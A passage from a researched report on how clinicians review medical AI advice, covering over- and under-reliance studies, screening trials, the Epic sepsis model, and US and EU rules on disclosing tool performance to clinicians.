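| Very experienced | 5.5 | 5.0 | 71% | 72% |

Only the very experienced readers did better than the AI alone, and their margin of about one point is too small to mean much. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), this group had five readers, compared with 11 in each of the others.

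The result also depends on which cases the right-advice figures cover. The study's abstract gives one figure per group, and it is unclear whether that figure includes the 10 training mammograms, for which every suggestion was right. If it does, one consistent way to calculate accuracy is over all 50 mammograms, where the AI's accuracy was 76%. The very experienced readers then score 73% and the inexperienced ones 65%, and no group is more accurate than the AI.

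The column of overruled suggestions is surprising because this study is the field's best-known demonstration of over-reliance, yet its inexperienced readers lost more than twice as many correct answers by overruling correct suggestions as they gained by overruling incorrect ones. Part of that loss is ordinary disagreement about neighbouring BI-RADS categories. The study has no unaided readings, so nobody can apply the second test, which compares the reviewed result with the clinician alone.

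### Why the rates change with the AI's accuracy

Real clinicians would behave differently as the AI improved, so c and w from an experiment may not hold for a tool with a different accuracy. The table of 10,000 patients doesn't account for this, because it combines c and w from an experiment with the accuracy of a real tool.

If reviewers become more complacent as errors become rarer, they accept more right recommendations, which raises c, and more wrong ones, which lowers w. A more accurate tool's remaining errors also tend to be in hard cases that clinicians get wrong too, which lowers w even if reviewers stay alert.

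If c rises to 0.99 and w falls to 0.20 with the 95% accurate AI, the final accuracy is 95.05%, almost the same as the AI's alone. A reviewer who accepts everything has c = 1 and w = 0, so the final accuracy is exactly p.

Both rates can also shift with how common the disease is among the cases a clinician reads. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a reader study of AI support, raises the possibility that radiologists subconsciously change how readily they call a mammogram suspicious when software has increased the proportion of cancers among the mammograms they read. Values of c and w from an experiment are therefore at best a starting point, and the calculation should use values that the hospital measures at its own error rate.

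### When errors have unequal costs

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so a missed heart attack lowers it as much as an unnecessary blood test does, even though missing a heart attack is much more harmful.

Weighting corrected and introduced errors by the harm they cause solves this problem. In the invented example with the 95% accurate AI, clinicians corrected 200 errors and introduced 285. If the average corrected error would have done more than about 1.4 times as much harm as the average introduced one (285/200), the review is worth having even though it lowers accuracy. Conversely, a review that raises accuracy can be harmful if it mostly prevents needless tests but occasionally leads a doctor to abandon a correct cancer diagnosis.

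In the intensive care simulation by Festor and colleagues, physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 98% of a real dosing tool's recommendations were safe and physicians behaved the same way. In 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe doses and 284 of the 980 safe ones, so only 71% of their decisions would count as correct. But a physician who stops a safe dose normally gives their own instead, which may be just as good for the patient, while an extreme dose of a vasopressor can kill. The review could therefore easily be worthwhile, provided the physicians have time for 284 unnecessary interventions.

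### Two reliance rates

Researchers record the clinician's answer before and after the AI's advice and look at the cases where the AI disagreed with the first answer. This lets them distinguish clinicians who gave up a right answer from those who never had one, which they can't do using only clinicians' accuracy when the AI is wrong.

The two reliance rates come from these cases:

- The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the clinician switches to the right answer, out of those where the clinician started wrong and the AI was right.
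- The retention rate is the share of cases in which the clinician keeps the right answer, out of those where the clinician started right and the AI was wrong.

A low adoption rate means under-reliance and a low retention rate means over-reliance. Calibrated reliance requires both rates to be high, because a doctor who ignores the AI completely still has a perfect retention rate.

The effect of each rate depends on how often the disagreements it applies to occur. In another invented example, the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Clinicians' first answers are right in 80% of those 900 and in half of the other 100, so the AI could correct the clinician in 180 cases and mislead them in 50. If the adoption rate is 60%, the retention rate is 70%, and clinicians keep right answers that the AI agrees with, the pair gets 863 cases right, compared with 770 for the clinicians alone and 900 for the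 AI alone. Raising the adoption rate by 20 percentage points would add 36 right answers, compared with 10 for the same increase in the retention rate.

So with an accurate AI, rejecting good advice can cost more right answers than accepting bad advice, even when clinicians are fairly gullible.

### Evidence of under-reliance

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays alone, with the AI's estimated probability of each abnormality, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference diagnoses. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, although seeing the clinical history did.

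The participants took the AI's predictions into account, because their estimates moved towards them. The predictions helped when the AI's confidence was very high and did harm when it was low. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain and harmed those who were confident.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this pattern to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of pneumonia at 70%, and the AI also gives 70%. If the two estimates were independent and the chance before either reading was 50%, the combined probability would be about 84%. But if both estimates are based on the same shadow, the AI adds almost nothing, and a radiologist who moves to 84% is counting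 the shadow twice.

In the paper's mathematical model, the second mistake, treating overlapping evidence as independent, can make people's diagnoses worse than they were without the AI. People who only give the AI too little weight still benefit from it, but less than they could. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore correct only the first mistake and might make the second worse.

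Hospitals also can't easily identify which clinicians will benefit. In a separate analysis of 140 radiologists and 324 chest X-ray cases, the effect of AI help varied considerably between individuals, but years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging, previous use of AI tools and skill without the AI all failed to predict it. A naive analysis that measured skill and improvement on the same cases made weak readers appear to gain the most, because anyone who has an unlucky run of unaided readings will probably do better next time, with or without help. The apparent effect vanished when the researchers measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another. The size of the AI's error on a case was a more useful predictor, with smaller errors bringing larger gains.

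Cardiologists showed under-reliance more plainly in a trial on severe aortic stenosis, a dangerous narrowing of the valve that blood passes through as it leaves the heart. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists were given 200 heart ultrasound studies, half from patients with severe disease. The AI identified all 100 severe cases. The cardiologists found 79.4% of them without the AI and 83.8% with it, a difference of 4.4 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 9.2) that could be due to chance. The trial's main measure of accuracy did not improve significantly either.

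The cardiologists had missed 20.6% of the severe cases without the AI, so seeing a correct answer from it removed only about a fifth of their misses. Most of the misses were in the low-gradient form of the disease, in which the pressure difference across the valve is lower than the severity of the narrowing would suggest. None of the five consistently accepted the AI's recommendation. They finished about 24% faster with it, so the AI may have affected their reading time more than their conclusions.

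Some of their scepticism may have been reasonable. The AI also flagged 18 of the 50 patients with moderate stenosis, which makes it 91% accurate over all 200 studies, not 100%. In an ordinary clinic, where far fewer patients have severe disease, a larger share of its flags would be false by the same standard. Playford and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the company behind the software, Echo IQ, argue that the flagged moderate cases had signs of heart damage and may deserve attention anyway. Accuracy does improve significantly in another of the paper's analyses, but that analysis leaves out the one cardiologist who got worse, which the researchers decided to do after seeing the results.

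Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), looked for both kinds of failure across six sets of cases, including knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy videos. More than 300 medical professionals recorded a diagnosis, saw advice from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time, and gave a final answer. The advice raised accuracy by 2 points according to the abstract and by 3.5 points according to the pooled analysis.

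When the professionals were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer a little over a third of the time. They kept an initially correct answer more than 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. Both figures are approximations from the paper's pooled odds, which differ slightly between its text and its table. Results also varied by task. Radiologists reading knee scans were the least likely to change their answers, while the seven orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays accepted correct advice more often than they rejected it.

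Cabitza and colleagues conclude that disuse, their term for under-reliance, is more common and does more damage than over-reliance. The counts support that for these experiments. Their headline score for "appropriate reliance", a pooled 28%, is less informative because it counts a clinician who was right, saw the AI agree and stayed exactly as confident as before as a failure, although nothing went wrong. A score built this way also has no natural chance level, although Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) cite the result as "well below chance" in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*.

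The order of events probably explains some of the difference between these results and those for the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions on mammograms. Everyone in the six experiments had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and people defend answers they have committed to. Also, most researchers studying automation bias look at what happens when the AI is wrong, and those cases can't reveal under-reliance. Neither body of work shows that clinicians in general trust AI too much or too little, and the same clinician can trust it too much in one case and too little in the next.

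When a tool outperforms its users, the usual outcome may be that review improves on the clinician alone but not on the AI alone. In a study of prostate cancer diagnosis from MRI scans, *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), doctors with AI consistently did better than doctors alone but worse than the AI, because they rejected too much of its good advice. However, combining the answers of several doctors who had each used the AI could beat the AI alone. Different doctors presumably overrule the AI in different places, so pooling their answers removes some of the needless overruling and keeps the corrections that most of them agree on.

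### Reviewing only some of the cases

If reviewing everything wastes good advice and exhausts reviewers, a hospital might reserve human attention for the cases where it helps.

For their chest X-rays, Agarwal and colleagues compared three options at each level of the AI's prediction: the radiologist alone, the AI alone, and the radiologist with the AI. They then chose the best option for each level, allowing for the cost of the radiologist's time. Most cases went either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. The fewest went to the radiologist with the AI, although the usual arrangement is for a clinician to see the AI's output for every patient. This result depends on the mistakes described above. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information, many more cases would go to the radiologist with the AI.

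This is a calculation from experimental data, not a trial of a working service. Its obvious weakness is that the AI's own prediction determines who reads the case, so an error the AI makes with high confidence would reach the patient unchecked. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that AI is reliable on common presentations but fails on rare ones, and that automating routine work leaves clinicians with only the hardest cases. They expect this to cause complacency and a rapid loss of expertise. Their paper does not measure these effects, but the worry about expertise is hard to dismiss, because doctors learn what abnormal looks like partly by seeing many normal cases. They describe one precaution, a second program that flags patients who differ markedly from those in the training data. A hospital could send these patients to a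 clinician however confident the AI was.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises an argument by W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan. He says most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate medical AI, so regulation that relies on them to correct it sets them up to fail. For now, he would give clinicians clear and limited roles. In the longer run, he wants the US Food and Drug Administration to require developers to evaluate how their tools might perform with minimal clinician oversight, the conditions the tools would face in places with little medical expertise. Experts would audit random samples of cases once the tools were in use.

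Random audits can reveal the tool's error rate, but they need to be large. If a tool makes a serious error in 1% of cases, an audit of 100 cases has a 37% chance of containing no such errors, and an audit needs about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one. An audit also comes too late for the patients whose cases it covers. The clinics that would gain most from a tool that needs no specialist are often least able to check it locally. Price himself notes that many smaller and underfunded hospitals lack the staff for local testing. Local testing matters because a tool can do well where it was built and fail elsewhere, as happened with a pneumonia detector that had learned features of its original hospital instead of signs of disease.

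A less drastic option, used in breast screening, is to keep at least one human reader on every case and vary the number of readers. In the MASAI trial, software scored every examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The radiologists also had the AI's output to support their decisions. This approach cut the reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

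*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in The Lancet, gives the final results, which are the strongest evidence for any of these alternatives. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% under standard double reading (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers overall and 27% fewer invasive ones of subtypes other than luminal A, which tends to be less aggressive.

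The expert panel points out that the overall fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if interval cancers don't fall. At the published rates per 1,000 women, sensitivity would have reached about 78% with no fall in interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, and finding those would not have helped the women. The panel thinks this is unlikely to be true of most of them, because they were mainly small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

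MASAI shows that radiologists with AI did at least as well as radiologists without it, with far less reading. It had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software. It also tested triage and decision support together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

EDITH, a larger trial of AI-assisted breast cancer screening, may reduce some of this uncertainty. England launched it in November 2026, and it is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun.

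The results of any such rule also depend on the software used. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one AI model and found that the older gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening, and the newer to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, updating the software would reduce the share of these cancers read by only one radiologist from about 13% to 6.5%. Both versions gave their top score to about 45% of interval cancers, which appear between screenings, so a second radiologist would not have seen the mammograms of more than half of the women with these cancers.

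## What clinicians should be told before use, and what the rules require

Radiologists who switch to the newer version of that screening software should expect different mistakes, but they can only do so if someone tells them about the change. People disagree about how much performance information, such as accuracy figures, software updates and known weaknesses, each clinician needs.

### What a full briefing contains

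In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists what it recommends that developers explain to clinicians who use certain kinds of software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal certification of hospital record software, had a longer list. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), it included the uses a tool is not meant for and the source of the tool's funding. The table combines the main items from both lists.

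| Item | What it lets a reviewer do |
| --- | --- |
| Intended use and patients | Set aside a result for someone the tool was not built for, such as a child scored by a tool for adults |
| Inputs | Notice that a missing or wrong value has distorted the result |
| Training data | Judge whether the developers had many patients like this one |
| Validation results by patient group and site | Decide how much other evidence to ask for before accepting the result |
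| Known failures | Look harder where the tool is weak |
| Changes since validation | Tell whether the published figures still describe the software in use |

Information about the software's inputs may be the most useful item in an individual patient's care. Suppose a score for deteriorating patients uses blood lactate, and fills in a normal value when the laboratory has not yet reported one. A doctor who knows this will not be reassured by a low score while the lactate result is pending. FDA recommends that the software point out missing, corrupted or unexpected values, so the doctor would not have to remember how the score handles them.

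Validation results for a patient group show how well a tool works for that group more directly than the training data does. A tool may work well for a group that is rare in the training data, or badly for one that is common. But the validation results are informative only if the group was large enough. If a tool found 18 of 20 cancers in one group of women, its true sensitivity for them could plausibly lie anywhere between about 68% and 99%.

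Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives a reason to include a tool's funding in a clinical briefing. It describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance, and vendors are paid partly from the savings on denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. These are payment decisions, and the figures don't prove that the incentive caused the refusals, but a reviewer who knew about the incentive would have reason to look closely at each refusal.

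### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Take a tool that flags 97% of the patients who have a condition (its sensitivity) and clears 89% of those who don't (its specificity). Its positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are right, also depends on prevalence, the proportion of patients who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

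The table shows what happens to 10,000 patients in two clinics that use the same tool.

| Prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value | Cases missed | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 485 | 1,045 | 32% | 15 | 89.4% |
| 50% | 4,850 | 550 | 90% | 150 | 93.0% |

In the first clinic, two in three flags are false, so a reviewer should look for other evidence before acting on one. In the second, nine in ten are right, and a reviewer who dismissed them freely would do a lot of harm. "All clear" results are less reliable in the second clinic, where about one in 31 is wrong, compared with about one in 565 in the first, so the specialist reviewers have more reason to double-check a patient the tool has cleared.

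Overall accuracy does not show any of this. It differs by less than four percentage points between the clinics. In the first clinic, a program that cleared every patient would be 95% accurate, better than the real tool, but would miss every patient who has the condition.

Clinicians can use the same formula for one patient. A doctor who put the chance of disease at 20% before seeing a flag should raise it to about 69% afterwards. But that is only correct if the doctor's estimate and the tool's are based on different evidence, which Agarwal's radiologists wrongly assumed.

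Sensitivity and specificity can also change from one clinic to another. The heart ultrasound software that Playford and colleagues tested correctly cleared 82% of all patients without severe valve disease, but only 64% of those with moderate disease. A clinic that sees mostly moderate disease would get far more false alarms than it would expect from the overall figure.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

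Epic's sepsis score is the best-known case of a tool that performed worse in a hospital than its developer had reported. Epic's documentation gave an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the score there and reported 0.63 in 2021. The area under the curve is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

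About 7% of the hospital stays involved sepsis. That low prevalence explains some of the false alarms, but not most of the shortfall. At the same prevalence, the hypothetical tool with 97% sensitivity and 89% specificity would be right in 40% of its alerts, compared with 12% for Epic's score.

A briefing with Epic's figures would have misled the staff at Michigan by giving them more confidence in the score than its performance there justified. Site-by-site results would have shown them that figures from one hospital might not hold in another, but only a local test could have given them the right number. With that number, the most useful thing to tell a nurse would have been that the absence of an alert meant very little, a one-sentence warning aimed at omission errors.

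Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The objection is fair, but it also means that the developer's published figures were not meant to describe an untuned model on a new ward. Epic has since revised the model, so the Michigan results apply to an old version.

### Should every clinician know all of this?

The argument for giving clinicians full information about a tool is that anyone responsible for a decision must be able to judge its basis. They can't do this from the recommendation alone, because the tool's performance varies with the hospital and the patient group.

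I take the first premise to be sound, but it requires less than full disclosure.

Doctors are responsible for decisions based on potassium results, but they leave validating the analyser to the laboratory and don't read how it was done. They can still judge the test responsibly because they know when to distrust it. For example, they know that blood cells bursting in the tube will raise the reading, so they repeat a surprising result before treating it.

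The Michigan results support the second premise well. They show that someone has to know how a tool performs locally, though not every clinician needs to. But some of this knowledge is useful only at the bedside. For example, a hospital committee may know that a skin tool performs poorly on scarred skin, but only the doctor can see that a particular patient has a scar.

The first objection to full briefings is the time they take. ONC's list had 31 items, so a doctor who used ten tools would have had 310 to read. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC dropped the list partly because clinicians rarely opened it during care. This is limited evidence against briefing clinicians before use, because HIMSS notes that developers could put the information behind a link, and a doctor is unlikely to follow one in the middle of a consultation. A short briefing before first use would take up the doctor's time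 only once. FDA advises avoiding overload by putting the information that matters most for the decision first and keeping further detail available.

A second objection is that average figures don't identify which cases are wrong. A doctor who knows that two flags in three are false still doesn't know which two, and can use the figure only to decide how much checking a flag deserves. But a doctor who also knows which inputs the tool uses and where it is known to fail can identify particular patients for whom it may be wrong, such as one whose lactate is missing.

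Critics also argue that the hospital is better placed than the clinician to hold this knowledge. It can count errors over thousands of patients, compare vendors and refuse to buy a bad tool, none of which a clinician can do between appointments. Nonalgorithmic reports that some public commenters on ONC's proposal said the real readers of the list were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. But many small hospitals have no such teams, as Price pointed out about local testing.

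These premises favour giving the hospital the whole file and the clinician a short version: the local predictive values, the patients and inputs for which the tool is unreliable, and notice of any update that changes these. It takes experiments to determine whether even this short version helps clinicians catch errors.

### The US test for independent review

In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The software must meet four criteria:

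- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors and laboratory tests.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

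The first criterion rules out the mammogram, X-ray and tissue-image software in the experiments described earlier, however well its users understand it. For software that works from text and numbers, the fourth criterion often matters most. If a tool meets all four criteria, its developer can sell it without the FDA examining its accuracy. In effect, the law substitutes a clinician's ability to check the tool for the agency's evaluation.

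FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026 and issued the current version on 29 January. It recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating the intended users and patients, the inputs, how they built and validated the algorithm, and what is unknown about the individual patient. The description of the data should let clinicians judge whether the data represent their own patients, and the study results should show any groups in which the tool is untested or performs unevenly. These are recommendations, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

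The guidance defines automation bias much as Mosier did, and adds that the bias increases in urgent situations because people lack the time to consider other information. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision therefore fails the fourth criterion, whatever its documentation contains. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid active regulation, but FDA will regulate it as a device if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. By that reasoning, an alert that calls a nurse to a patient with suspected sepsis would also be a device.

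Lawyers have criticized this. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute.

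Cooley is right that the citation offers little support, but newer clinical experiments leave little doubt that wrong advice can mislead physicians. The evidence that urgency makes this worse is weaker. In Rosbach's study, pathologists abandoned no more correct calls under a countdown than without one, although the countdown did move their estimates closer to the AI's.

A bigger difficulty is that the fourth criterion concerns what the software enables a clinician to do. It doesn't require developers to measure whether clinicians review the basis for a recommendation, although FDA says some may need usability testing. In Biro's study, the physicians' only task was to review and edit, and they still missed most of the errors.

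The 2026 guidance also relaxed an earlier restriction. According to Cooley, FDA's 2022 position was that software had to offer more than one recommendation to escape regulation. FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. A doctor can accept a single recommendation with a click, without having to choose between options. The condition is also hard to apply, because somebody has to know that only one option is appropriate, and doctors often consult the tool to find that out.

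### US model cards and their removal

ONC's list of 31 items, known as a "model card", was the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). ONC finalised it in late 2023, and developers had until the end of 2024 to comply. It applied to predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts and readmission scores, that came with certified record software. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels.

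ONC proposed to abolish these requirements in December 2025, in a package of changes called HTI-5. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The duty had then been in force for less than a year, which left little time to demonstrate its usefulness.

The final rule came out on 26 October 2026. ONC had wanted to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed only 14, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It kept the plan to remove the model cards. Developers also no longer have to manage the risks of these tools, including checking for model drift, the gradual change in a tool's performance as patients and practices change (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).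 The removal takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

Nonalgorithmic lists three reasons ONC gave for removing the cards: they were little used during care, the compliance burden discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole package, so the cost of the cards alone can't be worked out from it.

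The first reason supports sending the information to people who will read it, and ONC could have required developers to send it to hospital safety teams. The appeal to the FDA is incomplete because many decision-support tools in record software fall outside FDA device regulation. Nonalgorithmic goes slightly too far in concluding that only the nondiscrimination rule still applies to those tools. A developer who relies on the 2016 exemption must still enable clinicians to review the basis of a recommendation, but nobody checks this before the tool goes on sale, and the FDA's list of what to provide is not binding.

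Hospitals can still use their purchase contracts to ask for the 31 items, and ask again with each update, as Nonalgorithmic advises. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital that buys whatever its record vendor offers has much less bargaining power and is less able to test the tool itself.

### The EU AI Act

European law is more explicit about which information goes to the hospital and which goes to the reviewer. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) write in *The EU AI Act* that most clinical AI is likely to count as "high-risk" under the AI Act. Three of the Act's articles are relevant to human review.

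Article 13 requires developers to give instructions to the "deployer", which in health care is usually the hospital. The instructions must cover the tool's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and input data, and any changes the developer planned in advance. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the tool performs for particular groups and explain how to interpret its output.

Article 14 requires the tool's design to enable the people who oversee it to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. This last requirement is hard to assess, because people can be aware of a bias and still be influenced by it.

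Article 26 requires the hospital itself to follow the instructions, monitor the tool and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two junior physicians who gave way to the nurse in Festor's simulation show why authority and support deserve as much attention as training. Support includes time, and 30 seconds per patient is not enough for staff who are told to overrule the AI.

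Dennstädt and colleagues expected these duties to apply from August 2026 and cited a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has since postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives two new dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices. Until then, the EU's medical device rules still apply to the software, but Article 26 does not require hospitals to appoint trained overseers for it.

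### What device makers publish

FDA regulation does not guarantee that clinicians can find this information either. A 2025 audit in *npj Digital Medicine* scored the public summaries of 1,012 FDA-reviewed AI devices on 17 points of transparency, such as whether they described the training data and reported accuracy. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no performance figure.

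Developers may give hospitals more information than they publish, so the audit probably understates what a determined buyer can obtain. It does describe what a doctor can find when looking up a device alone. Better disclosure would also show how little evidence there is for some devices. The Regulatory Review reports that under 2% of cleared devices are supported by a randomised trial.

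## Whether being informed helps clinicians catch errors

Telling clinicians more about a tool makes their review safer only if it helps them catch more of its mistakes. Researchers have tested this by giving people an overall accuracy figure, a general warning that the tool makes mistakes, a description of where it makes them, or feedback on its mistakes during use. Some of these experiments recruited doctors, while others used students and paid online participants, who are imperfect substitutes for doctors.

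### An overall accuracy figure

In *Are GP Residents Taking Prior Information on AI Accuracy into Account*, Schulz, Zwaan and colleagues (2026) asked 83 doctors training in general practice to classify 50 photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. For each photograph, the residents gave their own answer, saw a suggestion they believed came from an AI, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the AI as more accurate for one block of photographs and less accurate for the other, although the suggestions were equally accurate in both.

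The label had no detectable effect on how much the residents relied on the AI or how often they were right. Whichever label they saw, they did slightly better with the AI's help than either they or the AI did alone. The high-accuracy label raised their average confidence from 6.81 to 7.05 on a ten-point scale, but the low-accuracy label did not change it significantly.

The odds that a resident would switch to the AI's answer were about twice as high when the AI was right as when it was wrong. Schulz and colleagues read this as some ability to tell good advice from bad, but the residents' confidence in their own answers is a simpler explanation. When there are only two possible answers, a resident who disagrees with the AI must be wrong whenever the AI is right. People are often less sure of their wrong answers, so the residents may have given those up more easily without judging the advice.

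The experiment compared one figure with another, so it can't show whether showing a figure is better than showing none. All participants had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have reduced the label's influence.

Other evidence suggests that giving clinicians a figure for an AI's performance changes their attitudes more easily than their decisions. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a preprint review of 45 studies, describes one study in which sharing an AI's performance figures raised clinicians' trust in it. The radiologists in Gaube's study thought less of advice labelled as an AI's but still followed it. Existing attitudes do matter, since clinicians who already distrusted AI generally accepted fewer of its recommendations. A line of text on a screen may not be enough to create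 an attitude that strong.

Knowing an AI's true accuracy may not make a doctor a better reviewer, even if the doctor takes the figure seriously. Suppose an AI is right in 96% of yes-or-no cases, a doctor is right in 80%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 224 times. The AI will be right in 192 of those disagreements and the doctor in 32. A doctor who knows both figures, and nothing else that separates the cases, should accept the AI's answer every time. That raises the doctor's accuracy to 96%, but it also means the doctor doesn't correct the 32 AI errors that he or she would otherwise have caught. Real tools come with figures like this, and participants in a heart-sound experiment described in the next section knew that their AI was 96% accurate.

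To keep the 32 corrections, the doctor needs a way to tell them apart from the other 192 cases, and an average doesn't provide one.

The calculation also depends on the doctor's own accuracy, which many doctors don't know. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) analyses what appear to be the same 227 radiologists that Agarwal and colleagues studied. Their average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. This correlation is a reason to try giving radiologists their own results, but it doesn't show that doing so would help them.

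### A general warning

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which members of the public played the part of clinicians. Participants first sorted pictures of 60 tissue samples for an invented disease by whether most of the cells were dark or light. The AI's suggestion, shown above each picture, was right for 50 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same mixture of cells, split 60 to 40. Participants then sorted 25 more samples without the AI.

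The first experiment tested an accuracy figure, worded in two ways, and the other two tested a statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| Participants | Message about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 175 students | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
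| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 198 online volunteers | Warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 243 online volunteers | Warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | Warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend quoting a tool's error rate rather than its accuracy. This is easy to do, but the evidence for it is weak. Students who read "20% wrong" did better than students who saw no figure, but only in the second half of the AI's ten errors, and they never differed significantly from students who read "80% correct". The students who saw no figure followed the AI's mistakes most often, yet afterwards they gave the best estimate of its error rate (22%, when the true rate was about 17%). They had evidently noticed that the AI was often wrong but still copied it.

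The general warning worked in the second experiment but not in the third, at least while participants were using the AI. Warned participants in the third experiment followed the AI's mistakes 32% of the time, eight times the error rate of people who sorted the same samples without AI.

The third experiment also provides the main evidence on whether a warning stops people from repeating an AI's mistakes later, when they work without it. Once the AI was off, the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, and the warned group did not. But the direct test of the warning is the comparison between the warned and unwarned groups, which did not differ significantly.

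None of these participants were clinicians, who know more and have a patient to think about, so the sizes of the effects can't be carried over to a hospital. But the task was far easier to check than a mammogram, because participants only had to see which colour was in the majority. Being unable to check the AI therefore can't explain why warned participants followed it, and clinicians often have that added difficulty. Medical training may not help much, since the physicians in the invented-disease experiments followed false labels much as the public had.

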